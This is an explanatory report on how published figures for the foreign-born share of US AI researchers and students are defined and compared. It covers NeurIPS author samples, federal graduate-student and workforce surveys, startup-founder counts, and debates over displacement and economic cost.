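# The foreign-born share of US AI researchers and students: what the data show

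## What the figures count

The foreign-born share of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and students in the United States matters to arguments over student visas, work permits and green cards, but published figures differ widely. Foreign-born workers made up 22% of people working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in the US in 2023, according to *STEM Talent* (2026), a report to Congress from the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation (NSF). In the same year, international students made up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences, according to *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson, 2026), a brief from a research group on trade and immigration.

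Both numbers are correct, but neither gives the share of US AI talent that comes from abroad, which is what people usually want to know. Nobody keeps an official count of AI researchers, so each source uses its own definition of the group. "From abroad" can also mean a foreign birthplace, a foreign passport, a temporary visa or a first degree from a foreign university.

### No official count

Federal statisticians sort workers by occupation, using categories that fit AI work badly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in April 2026 that occupational codes lag behind technical change and put quite different jobs under one label. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* tentatively schedules the next version of the federal classification to be finalized in 2027 and first used in 2028.

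Researchers therefore write their own definitions, and their counts differ widely. CSET at first counted everyone in 54 occupations whose members work on AI products or could do so, which gave 14 million workers in 2018, about 9% of US employment. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, found that the same method would now give nearly 28 million. Their own definition covers only people who contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. They used 1,023 job advertisements hand-labelled by experts to help train a classifier, which they applied to every US advertisement in a large commercial database. They then multiplied the share of AI-development advertisements in each occupation by that occupation's employment, which gave about 519,000 workers, or 0.3% of the workforce. This estimate assumes that advertisements mirror existing jobs,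 which they say nobody has tested directly for AI roles.

The broad definition links to census data, which include birthplace, but it covers millions of people who have never built an AI system. The narrow definition excludes them but relies on worker profiles of jobs, schooling and skills, which don't directly show where people come from.

Other figures count degrees. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, first had to define which degrees count as AI training, because no such list existed. US universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 labelled "computer science". The council reviewed 2,320 fields of study and judged 154 relevant, including some, such as chemical engineering, that matter only for making hardware. Noncitizens earned 59% of the 2022 doctorates in those fields. (The report's summary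 gives "nearly half", which does not match.) A stricter or looser list could well give a different percentage.

### Four markers of origin

The National Science Board counts anyone born outside the US and its territories as foreign-born, whatever their current citizenship. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* instead defines a foreign-born person as someone who was not a US citizen at birth. So a child born in Munich to American parents counts as foreign-born under the first definition but not the second.

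**Citizenship** separates US citizens, including naturalised ones, from everyone else. A green card holder is a noncitizen, even after thirty years in the country.

**Visa status** is a narrower measure still. An international student is a student on a temporary visa, which excludes immigrants who hold green cards or citizenship. Some counts exclude more people. *International S&E graduate students on visas enrolled in U.S. higher education institutions* (2026) includes students on F-1 visas who attend in person and leaves out anyone approved for optional practical training, which lets foreign students work in their field. It comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the part of the NSF that runs the main surveys of US science students and workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Foreign-Born Population* explains that the Bureau surveys foreign-born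 people regardless of legal status and cannot tabulate them by it, so census data cannot identify visa holders.

**Undergraduate origin** means the country where a researcher took a first degree. Analysts use it as a stand-in for birthplace because CVs usually list degrees but seldom a place of birth. The best-known example is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that follows the careers of conference authors. MacroPolo labels its charts "based on undergraduate degrees", but in its commentary it also calls people "foreign nationals", although a degree doesn't establish citizenship.

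Someone who was born in India, came to the US at five, went to school and college there and is now a citizen is foreign-born by birthplace but American by each of the other three markers. One such case is Munjal Shah, a co-founder of Hippocratic AI, who came from India at seven and whom Anderson includes among the immigrant founders. The table compares this type of career with three others.

| Person | Birthplace | Citizenship | Temporary visa | Undergraduate origin |
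|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in India, came to the US at five, US college, naturalised | Foreign | US | No | US |
| Born in India, college in India, now a US doctoral student on an F-1 visa | Foreign | Foreign | Yes | India |
| Born in India, came for a US college degree, now has a green card | Foreign | Foreign | No | US |
| Born in Ohio, college in Britain, now works in California | US | US | No | Britain |

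Classifying people by the country of their undergraduate degree can count immigrants as American or US-born people as foreign, as the last two rows show. The first error is probably larger. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, noncitizens received 11% of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees from US institutions in 2022, and a tracker that goes by first degree would count all of those graduates as American.

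More than half of foreign-born STEM workers in the US were citizens in 2023. The National Science Board reports that 52% were naturalised citizens, 5% were citizens by birth (born abroad to American parents) and 42% were noncitizens. Of all 36 million STEM workers, 22% were foreign-born but only about 9% were noncitizens, so counting everyone born abroad as a noncitizen would more than double the noncitizen total.

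The gap also depends on the country of birth. Noncitizens were 59% of Indian-born STEM workers, 48% of those born in China and 12% of those born in Vietnam, so counting by citizenship instead of birthplace leaves out most of the Vietnamese-born and fewer than half of the Indian-born. Germany is unusual because 62% of STEM workers born there had been US citizens from birth, probably in large part the children of American military families.

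These proportions may not hold for AI workers. The Board's definition of STEM includes nurses, carpenters and electricians, and only 27% of the workers it covers are in science and engineering occupations. Indian-born workers are the largest foreign-born group in those occupations, and most Indian-born STEM workers are not citizens, so the noncitizen share could be higher among AI workers than in STEM overall, but the Board's figures do not show whether it is.

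### Whom the sources count

Four groups stand in for "AI talent" in most of the published figures.

Authors at leading conferences are the closest to what people mean by top researchers. The usual sample comes from NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, about a quarter of those submitted. The sample leaves out people who build AI inside companies without publishing.

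Graduate students in computing fields are a much larger group, and government surveys cover them well. The group includes students in all areas of computing, not just AI, and master's students with no plans to do research. The figures describe people in training, some of whom will leave the country or the field.

Doctorate holders in computing jobs have finished their training and work in the US. The group spans several generations, so it includes people who arrived decades ago. It also covers fields of computing other than AI.

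Studies of company founders are common because founders are few and their names are public, so researchers can look up each one's history.

### Stock and flow

A stock is the number of people in a group at one moment, such as the US STEM workforce in 2023. A flow is the number who join or leave it during a period, such as those who earn doctorates in a given year. The Council of Economic Advisers describes three ways the stock of US AI workers changes: training at US institutions, migration into and out of the country, and moves by workers between AI and other fields.

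The foreign-born share of a country's AI researchers responds slowly to changes in arrivals, so reports of falling arrivals and of a steady share can both be true in the same year. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 600 of them foreign-born, and that every year 100 leave and 100 join, with 60 foreign-born people in each group. If foreign arrivals halve for a year, from 60 to 30, and nothing else changes, the country ends that year with 570 foreign-born researchers out of 970. The foreign-born share falls only from 60% to 59%.

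The figures also depend on which marker is used, because citizenship and visa status can change while birthplace and first degree do not. When a researcher from China naturalises, the number of noncitizens falls by one although nobody has left. A class of doctoral students that was 60% noncitizen at graduation may be far below that twenty years later, even if every member stayed in the US. A separate measure, the stay rate, gives the share of temporary visa holders who remain after their doctorates.

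### Founders and companies

Percentages also depend on the unit counted, such as founders or companies. In *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, a CSET study, Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot (2020) traced all 125 founders of the 50 US companies on Forbes's 2019 "AI 50" list, using LinkedIn profiles, company biographies, press coverage and some direct correspondence. They estimated that 53 founders (42%) were immigrants and found that 33 of the companies (66%) had at least one immigrant founder.

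Both percentages describe the same founders, but the company figure is higher because it counts every company with at least one immigrant founder. If a share *p* of founders are immigrants, every company has *n* founders and origins are mixed at random, the share of companies with at least one immigrant founder is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 42%, that gives 66% for teams of two and 80% for teams of three. The AI 50 companies averaged 2.5 founders each, so a company figure far above 42% was almost guaranteed. That figure is a fair measure of how many of these companies had an immigrant founder, but it is misleading if read as the share of AI founders who are immigrants.

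The 42% counts as native-born 13 founders for whom the researchers could find no public record of birthplace or early schooling. If all 13 were immigrants, the share would be 53%. The researchers also define an immigrant broadly, as anyone who was born abroad, attended high school abroad or began college abroad, and who later worked or studied in the US. Read literally, that includes an American who started a degree in Britain and came home.

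Later counts by company, from newer editions of the Forbes list, are similar. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Immigrants Started Nearly Two-Thirds of America's Top AI Companies* (2023) gives 28 of 43 US companies (65%). *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives 25 of 42 (60%). With lists this short, a single company changes the result by more than two percentage points, so the difference between 66% and 60% is not evidence of a decline.

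Anderson has a bigger sample, the 775 privately held US startups worth at least $1 billion in April 2026, but it covers every industry. The percentage varies widely with what is counted. Of these companies, 24% had a founder who came as an international student, 59% had at least one immigrant founder, 66% had a founder who was an immigrant or an immigrant's child, and 79% had an immigrant as a founder or in a senior post. About 32% were founded only by immigrants, a figure that follows from Anderson's data but is not among the brief's headline findings.

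Anderson argues that few of the immigrant-founded companies would exist in the US if their foreign-born founders had been kept out. This is plausible for the companies with no native-born founder, but much less certain for the 30% of immigrant-founded companies where native-born founders were the majority, because nobody can observe what they would have started without their foreign-born co-founders. Anthropic, for example, is on Anderson's list because of one British-born co-founder, Jack Clark.

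Even the country of origin can vary between sources. Anderson's table headed "place of birth" lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, under Canada, while IFP lists him under the Soviet Union. He counts as an immigrant either way, but the difference would change a ranking of countries.

Figures on founders are a poor substitute for figures on researchers, because some founders have never published a paper and most people who publish AI papers never start a company.

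## Samples of conference authors

Most claims about where top AI researchers come from go back to one study, MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the US and China. It published two editions of the tracker, one in 2020 covering authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and one in 2023 covering authors at the 2022 conference. Two counts from 2026 cover the 2025 conference.

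### How the tracker works

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of people whose papers NeurIPS accepted that year.
2. Find out where each person took a first degree, went to graduate school and works now.
3. Assign each person to the country of the first degree.
4. Count how many people from each country work in each country.

The 2020 edition traced 675 people in this way, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a newsletter summary of the study. An earlier MacroPolo study (2019) treated the first degree as a "first proxy" for origin and also looked at high schools where it could find them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), co-written by Matt Sheehan, who also co-wrote the 2020 edition, calls the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin".

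MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) uses "at US institutions" to describe anyone at an organisation headquartered in the US, so a researcher at Google's Zurich lab counts even if they have never lived in America.

It also includes graduate students. MacroPolo estimated that if every international student lost their visa, the number of top-tier AI students in the US would fall by more than 60% and the whole US pool of researchers by nearly 20%. Students must therefore have made up a little under a third of the pool. (MacroPolo had no visa records, so the estimate presumably treats every student with a foreign first degree as a visa holder.)

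### The 2019 and 2022 figures

In 2019, 59% of the sample worked at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 31% of this group had taken their first degree in the US, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe. The other 20% had taken theirs elsewhere. Altogether, 69% had a foreign first degree, which the 2020 edition rounds to "two-thirds".

These percentages describe about 400 people (59% of 675 is 398). If the sample was random and MacroPolo traced everyone in it, the 95% margin of error on the US share is

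1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 398) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

The foreign-degree share could have been from about 64% to 74%. The margin of error on the gap between the American and Chinese shares is wider, at about 7.5 points, so the 2019 data don't show which group was larger.

The counts also differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang, who checked where the Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions now work, found exactly 100 of them in the sample. But 27% of 398 is 107, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Weighting may be the reason, since MacroPolo described the two-thirds in its 2020 article as a share of papers, not of people. With 100 people, the Chinese share would be 25%, well within the margin of error.

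By 2022, the share of the sample at US institutions had dropped from 59% to 42%. MacroPolo states that Americans and Chinese together made up 75% of the researchers at those institutions, up from 58%, but it shows their separate shares only in a chart. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives the shares as 37% American and 38% Chinese. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* also gives 38% for the Chinese share.

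The share with a foreign first degree fell from 69% to 63%, although the share with a Chinese one rose from 27% to 38%. The share with a first degree from any other foreign country, including India and European countries, fell from 42% to 25%. People can cite this chart to argue either that US AI research came to depend more on China or that it came to depend less on foreigners.

Only the 11-point rise in the Chinese share is clearly larger than chance variation. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, it included about 280 people at US institutions, and the margin of error on a change between the two editions is about 7 points. The 6-point fall in the foreign share is within that margin.

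### How far a first degree misleads

Going by first degree counts some immigrants as American and some Americans as foreign, and a simple formula shows how far the two errors offset each other. Let *u* be the share of researchers with a US first degree, *b* the share of those who were born abroad, and *a* the share of people with foreign first degrees who were born in the US. The foreign-born share is then

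*ub* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

In 2022, 37% of the conference authors in the tracker's sample had first degrees from US universities, and 63% had foreign ones. Using 63% as the foreign-born share leaves out foreign-born people with US degrees and includes US-born people with foreign degrees. The nearest available figure for the foreign-born share of those with US degrees is the Council of Economic Advisers' 11%, the noncitizen share of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees. If nobody with a foreign degree was born in the US, the foreign-born share of the sample is about 67%, four points above the tracker's figure. The two errors cancel out only if about 6.5% of the people with foreign first degrees were born in the US. That seems high for graduates of Tsinghua or the Indian Institutes of Technology, though less so for people with British or Canadian degrees.

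The true value of *b* is probably above 11%, because immigrants who naturalised before college are foreign-born too. So 63% is more likely to underestimate the foreign-born share than to overestimate it. The headquarters rule may raise the estimate, since it counts Europeans who work for American companies in Europe. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* found that, outside universities, most top-tier researchers in Europe work for such companies.

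### What NeurIPS leaves out

MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, apparently because the conference accepts 20% to 25% of papers. But the acceptance rate is a share of papers, not researchers. Someone who submits four papers, each with a one-in-four chance, has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted. The "top 20%" therefore favors people who submit more papers and excludes those who submit none, such as company researchers whose work stays secret.

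Conference authors are also a tiny share of the people who build AI. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors worldwide, of whom perhaps 8,700 worked in the US. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that about 519,000 people in the US workforce develop AI.

Authorship is also a weak measure of importance. The tracker's headline shares record where authors came from, but not what they contributed or whether anyone used the result. MacroPolo acknowledged in its 2019 exercise that a fuller picture would require other measures, such as citations and machine-learning contests.

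Each country's share depends heavily on the cut-off. ITIF reports that in 2022, 47% of the top-tier group worldwide had first degrees from China and 18% from the US. Among the "most elite" researchers, roughly the top 2%, it reports 28% from the US and 26% from China. The elite group is much smaller, so its percentages are less certain.

### Counts of the 2025 conference

MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma, whom WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* identifies as MacroPolo's managing director, now heads Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In September 2026, Ma and Binyi Yang published Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a new edition of MacroPolo's work that uses authors from NeurIPS 2025.

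The sample is far larger than those in earlier editions. It has 10,280 people, about 40% of all authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that the career histories come from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

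Worldwide, 57% of the sampled conference authors had a first degree from China and 13% had one from the US. The Carnegie Endowment found that 34% worked in the US, and that the share of this US-based group with a first degree from China had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022.

About two-thirds of the authors working in the US had a foreign first degree. The study's main findings don't include this share, but other figures in it give a good approximation. Authors with a US first degree were 13% of the sample, and 89% of them worked in the US, so this group was 11.6% of the sample. Everyone working in the US made up 34.2% of the sample, so about 34% of them had a US first degree.

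The Economist made its own count of authors at the same conference in *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026. It found that roughly 35% of those at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, and about as many had one from an American university.

| Conference | Source | US first degree | Chinese first degree | Any foreign first degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
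| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 31% | 27% | 69% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 37% | 38% | 63% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | about 35% | about 35% | about 65% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | about 34% | up 4 points since 2022 | about 66% |

The last column has hardly changed in six years, even though NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019 and the share of its authors who work in the US has fallen sharply. Among those who work in the US, about two in three took a first degree in another country. Government surveys, which record country of birth, give a somewhat lower foreign-born share of 57% for doctorate-level computing workers, a broader group.

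Adding Carnegie's 4 points to MacroPolo's 38% would not give a reliable current Chinese share, because their figures for 2022 differ even though Carnegie describes its method as the same as MacroPolo's. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie's 2022 share of researchers working in the US as 46.4%, against MacroPolo's 42%. The Economist's 35% for 2025 is lower than MacroPolo's 38% for 2022, so it isn't certain that the Chinese share at US institutions has kept rising.

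Carnegie's sample includes more than 3,500 people working in the US, so its sampling error is under two points. A bigger problem is that it left out 60% of authors, and not at random, because the study needed a full career history and some people fill in their profiles more thoroughly than others. The Economist found that 51% of the conference's authors had first degrees from China, compared with Carnegie's 57%, and sampling error in a group this size can't explain the gap. Both could be right about the people they counted. If 57% of the authors in Carnegie's sample and 47% of the rest had Chinese first degrees, the overall share would be 51%.

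Other counts of the 2025 conference don't cover authors' origins. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every accepted paper but records only the institutions where authors work.

### Staff at the leading labs

Nobody appears to have published a full count of where the staff of the leading AI companies come from, but a few lists exist. The largest covers the people OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model. The Economist found that 15% of them had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). That is less than half the Chinese share among conference authors at American institutions, even though "at least one degree" is a looser test than a first degree. The list covers only one company and may include people who aren't researchers, but it gives some reason not to assume that a lab's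 staff resemble NeurIPS authors.

Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that Meta named 11 new researchers when it set up its superintelligence lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. This is one of the few figures that record birthplace directly, but Meta picked these people as star hires, so they don't represent its other researchers, let alone the industry.

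### Common misquotations

Writers often describe researchers educated in China as born there. The Economist presents its 35% as evidence of reliance on "Chinese-born researchers", ITIF also uses "Chinese-born", and Metz and Tan write of researchers "born and educated in China" when describing work that includes Sheehan and Zhuang's, which records only degrees. The label is probably accurate for most of the researchers counted, since most graduates of Chinese universities were born in China. But the figures leave out people who were born in China and went to college in America, so the Chinese-born share is probably higher than reported.

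A more damaging mistake is to treat a share of the world's researchers as a share of America's. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025), which Lawfare published in November, reports that about 72% of elite AI researchers have non-US undergraduate degrees. This matches the tracker's 2022 figure for the top 2% worldwide, of whom 28% had US first degrees. The sentence is accurate, but it names no country, and the article's subtitle is "Foreign-born researchers power America's AI advantage", so a reader could easily conclude that 72% of elite researchers in America are foreign-born. The 72% includes people who studied in Beijing or Paris and still work there.

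Among elite researchers working in the US, the foreign-educated share is lower than 72%, at roughly 51% to 56% based on the tracker's figures. In 2022, 57% of the elite group worked in the US, and 28% had a US first degree. If everyone with a US first degree worked in the US, they made up 28/57, or 49%, of the elite researchers there, and the foreign-educated made up 51%. If one in ten of the US-educated worked abroad, as in the wider 2019 sample, the foreign-educated share rises to 56%.

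### The unverified "Version 3.0"

Since MacroPolo closed, its name no longer reliably identifies who produced a figure. An earlier copy of its archive carried MacroPolo's regional breakdowns under a notice that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". The same address now hosts "MacroPolo Archive", which offers a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. Its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes it as "an independent research platform" but names no owner. Carnegie also labels its own study "v3.0".

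The site's pages contradict one another. The tracker page puts the share of top researchers educated in China at 38%, and the home page puts it at 47%. The article *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* is dated June 2020 but cites data from a 2024 conference. It lists Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot as authors, while the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* credits the 2020 study to Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee.

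It claims that only 11% of top researchers educated in China still work there, "down from 16% in 2019". The 2019 figure is wrong. Sheehan and Zhuang report from the original data that 37% were at Chinese institutions, and MacroPolo's own 2020 article gives 34% by physical location. The claimed decline is also wrong. The Carnegie Endowment found that the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

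## Government surveys of students and workers

Government surveys record visa status or birthplace directly, instead of inferring origin from where someone earned their first degree, as the conference samples do. However, they cover whole fields and occupations, not just AI.

### Where the 80% comes from

The most quoted student figures appear in the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026), which tabulates them from a federal survey. NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026) describes that survey as an annual census of US institutions that grant research-based master's degrees or doctorates, so its figures have no sampling error.

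The foundation picks out fields it considers related to AI and counts only full-time students. These are its figures for 2023:

| Field | Full-time graduate students | International students | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 113,633 | 90,570 | 80% |
| Electrical and computer engineering | 37,357 | 28,083 | 75% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 26,832 | 16,544 | 62% |
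| All three | 177,822 | 135,197 | 76% |

The last row is a simple sum that doesn't appear in the brief. Computing students make up 64% of the students in that row, and without them its share would be 70%.

In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy put the share at 70% across its selected AI-related fields and 71% in computing. The two overall figures may not cover the same fields, but the nine-point rise within computing is a real change. It came during a boom in master's enrolment. The number of full-time master's students on temporary visas in science, engineering and health more than doubled, from 76,093 in 2020 to 165,952 in 2023, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026).

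The share of graduate students on temporary visas varies a lot between branches of computing. NCSES's *Citizenship, ethnicity, and race of graduate students, by detailed field* has one category that names AI, which had 7,375 students in 2023, including part-timers. Of these, 61% held temporary visas, compared with 75% in computer science and 28% in information security. The 61% isn't the share for AI itself, because the category also includes informatics and other computing topics, and because many future AI researchers enrol in programs labelled computer science.

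### Part-time, master's and doctoral students

Counting part-time students lowers the temporary-visa share of computing graduate students from 80% to 65%. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics* shows 166,014 graduate students in computing in 2023, of whom 108,355 held temporary visas. The share drops this much because about 60% of citizens and green card holders studied part-time, compared with 16% of visa holders (calculated by subtracting the full-time figures from the totals). Student visas normally require full-time study. For the three fields together, counting part-time students lowers the share from 76% to 64%.

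The full-time figure may better describe the students a recruiter meets on campus, since many part-timers probably have jobs already. The count that includes part-timers is the right one for a statement about "graduate students in computing".

The 80% figure also mostly reflects master's students, who made up 83% of the full-time group. In 2023, 13,871 doctoral students in computing held temporary visas. Even if all of them studied full-time, they would have made up at most 73% of the 19,116 full-time doctoral students, so the share among full-time master's students must have been at least 81%.

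The two groups show different trends when part-time students are included. The 2024 figures below come from NCSES's *Graduate students in science, engineering, and health broad fields*.

| Year | All computing graduate students on temporary visas | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| 2023 | 65% | 66% | 62% |
| 2024 | 60% | 59% | 62% |

The doctoral share, which matters most for research, has hardly changed. The master's share fell by about six percentage points in one year, before the larger enrolment falls of 2025. NCSES dropped some institutions from the survey in 2024, but they had only 2,414 of the 143,530 master's students in computing in 2023, too few to explain the fall.

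### New doctorates

Temporary visa holders earned 61% of the doctorates in computer and information sciences that US universities awarded in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025) gives 58% for the same year, with 37% going to citizens and permanent residents. The remaining 5% presumably went to people whose citizenship is unknown. The Board leaves them out, which raises the temporary visa holders' share to 61% (58 divided by 95).

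A difference in denominators can look like a trend. ITIF's *Temporary Visa Holder Doctorate Recipients in S&E Fields Have Increased* (2024) put the share at 62% for 2023. Compared with the 58% for 2024, that suggests a drop of four points, but if the 2023 figure left out unknowns, the drop on the same basis was about one point.

### Workers

The National Science Board reports that 57% of people with doctorates who worked in the US as computer and mathematical scientists in 2023 were born abroad. The share was 22% among all STEM workers, a much broader group in which about half have no bachelor's degree.

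The two figures also come from different surveys, the 22% from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and the 57% from the National Survey of College Graduates. NCSES's *Foreign-born share of workers with a bachelor's degree or higher* (2026) limits the 57% to employed civilians aged 25 to 75. The college graduate survey samples people who answered the American Community Survey, so it can include immigrants who trained abroad as well as those with US degrees.

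The foreign-born share rises with degree level. Among science and engineering workers, it was 20% for those whose highest degree was a bachelor's, 39% for a master's and 46% for a doctorate. In computing and mathematics, it was 49% for a master's and 57% for a doctorate.

Much of the rise comes from US universities. International students earned 6% of science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2024, but 42% of master's degrees and 38% of doctorates. Most of those who earn doctorates stay in the US for years afterwards. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) estimates that 49% of STEM workers with doctorates were born abroad, and that about 70% of this foreign-born group (35% of all STEM workers with doctorates) earned their doctorate in the US.

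The Board reports that 71% of doctorate-level computer and mathematical scientists were US citizens, either native-born or naturalised, and 29% were noncitizens. Roughly half of those born abroad had therefore become citizens.

### Dependence on foreign talent

The National Foundation for American Policy takes the student shares as evidence that US technology companies need foreign workers. It argues that companies recruiting on campus find few citizens or permanent residents among full-time graduate students in key fields. To hire recent international students, companies usually have to apply for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Agarwal, writing for the Association of American Universities in *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*, similarly concludes from the worker figures that the US "relies heavily on foreign-born workers".

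The recruiting argument is stronger for research jobs than for software jobs. In the foundation's table, software developers made up 60% of the new H-1B positions that the Labor Department certified for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, and computer and information research scientists made up 6%. Software developer jobs often require only a bachelor's degree, so full-time graduate students are only part of the pool for them. US universities awarded about 122,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2024.

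Critics of high-skilled immigration, such as the computer scientist Norman Matloff, argue that a high foreign share may show that graduate study is a poor deal for Americans. The Board's earnings data give this some support. Median pay in science and engineering occupations in 2024 was $104,000 with a bachelor's degree, $120,000 with a master's and $131,000 with a doctorate. A student who spends five years on a doctorate with a $40,000 stipend gives up about $320,000 compared with someone earning the bachelor's median. Earning $27,000 more a year afterward, the graduate would need about 12 years to make that up, ignoring tax and interest. Those medians cover all ages and all of science and engineering, and pay at the leading AI companies can be far higher.

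A federal fellowship called CSGrad4US aims to bring more American graduates back to research. According to its grant description on HigherGov, many graduates have "outstanding job opportunities" and only a small fraction consider a doctorate in computing.

For foreign students, a US degree is also a way into the US labour market. Optional practical training lets STEM graduates work for up to three years, often while an employer applies for an H-1B for them. The Center for Immigration Studies' *A Record-Breaking 1,582,808 Foreign Students in 2024* calls such schemes, in a hostile label, "guestworkers programs for ostensible 'students'". Access to work clearly matters to applicants. In a survey that Clemens and colleagues use to argue against restrictions, prospective students put their likelihood of enrolling in the US at 67%, and at 48% if the government ended optional practical training.

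Even if Americans avoid doctorates because the returns are low compared with industry jobs that don't require one, universities and laboratories still rely on the foreigners who enrol. The two sides disagree about what would happen if fewer foreigners came. Critics expect pay and conditions to improve until more Americans apply, while the foundation and its allies expect the work to go undone or move abroad. Even if the critics are right, new American students would need years to finish their doctorates.

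Another objection, that universities recruit foreign students for their fees, fits master's programs well. In 2023, 74,204 of the 94,517 full-time master's students in computing mainly paid their own way. At least 81% of all the full-time master's students held visas. Even if every student with outside funding was a visa holder, nearly three-quarters of the visa holders mainly paid for themselves. The objection fits doctoral programs badly, because only 10% of full-time doctoral students in computing mainly paid their own way. Most had university or federal funding, often as research assistants.

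The surveys also don't measure ability, so a foreign share of 60% or 80% can't show whether foreign students are better than their American classmates. Clemens and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the economist Jennifer Hunt, which found that skilled workers who first came on student visas patented and published much more than comparable Americans. Hunt's study covered many fields and predates the current AI boom, so it is only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

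### Do foreign students displace Americans?

The share of foreign students in a graduate program doesn't show whether they displace Americans. Suppose a program has 60 foreign and 40 American students, and the foreign students stop coming. If the program had been turning away qualified Americans, it can now admit them, so foreign students had been displacing Americans. If it hadn't, it shrinks to 40 students. If the foreign students' fees had been paying for some of the American places, it shrinks below 40. The foreign share started at 60% in all three cases, so researchers have to look at what happens to the number of Americans when foreign enrolment changes.

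Clemens and colleagues review studies that do this and report that most find no systematic displacement of American students nationally, either in general or in STEM. The main exception is at the most selective universities. In a 2007 study, George Borjas, an economist whose work critics of immigration often cite, found displacement there but not nationally.

Kevin Shih (2017), by contrast, found that when outside events pushed foreign enrolment up, American enrolment also rose, partly because the extra tuition let universities expand their programs.

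Clemens and colleagues give little weight to the result for elite universities. They argue that a university with a fixed number of places must admit fewer of one group if it admits more of another, but that the number of STEM places in the country isn't fixed. This argument is convincing for master's programs in computing, where enrolment grew from 80,690 in 2020 to 143,530 in 2023, but less so for AI research. Places in a leading doctoral program depend on supervisors and funding, which grow slowly, and few of the students bring in tuition. Displacement there could matter to the Americans who miss out even if the national total doesn't change.

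Recent enrolment counts give mixed evidence on whether foreign students displace Americans. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of computing master's students on temporary visas fell by about 12,900, while the number of citizens and permanent residents rose by about 6,700. We would expect this pattern if foreign students had been displacing Americans. But among doctoral students both groups grew, by about 1,060 and 470 respectively. One year of national totals can't show cause, since Americans may have enrolled for other reasons, such as a harder job market.

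### The estimated cost of losing a third

Clemens and colleagues also estimate what the US would lose if a third fewer foreign STEM graduates of its universities entered the workforce each year. The National Academies commissioned the paper, and two of its three authors work at IFP, which favours more high-skilled immigration.

Foreign-born people with US doctorates are 34.6% of STEM workers with doctorates, so losing a third of them would reduce that workforce by 11.5%. The same method gives a loss of 6.2% for all STEM workers with at least a bachelor's degree.

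To turn this into money, the paper takes three more steps:

1. These workers are 4.7% of the labour force, so losing 6.2% of them lowers their share of it by 0.29 percentage points.
2. An earlier study of US cities from 1990 to 2010 linked each percentage point of foreign STEM workers to 0.27 to 0.54 points of annual productivity growth. The loss is then 0.08 to 0.16 points a year.
3. After ten years the economy is 0.8% to 1.6% smaller, which is $240 billion to $481 billion a year at its 2025 size.

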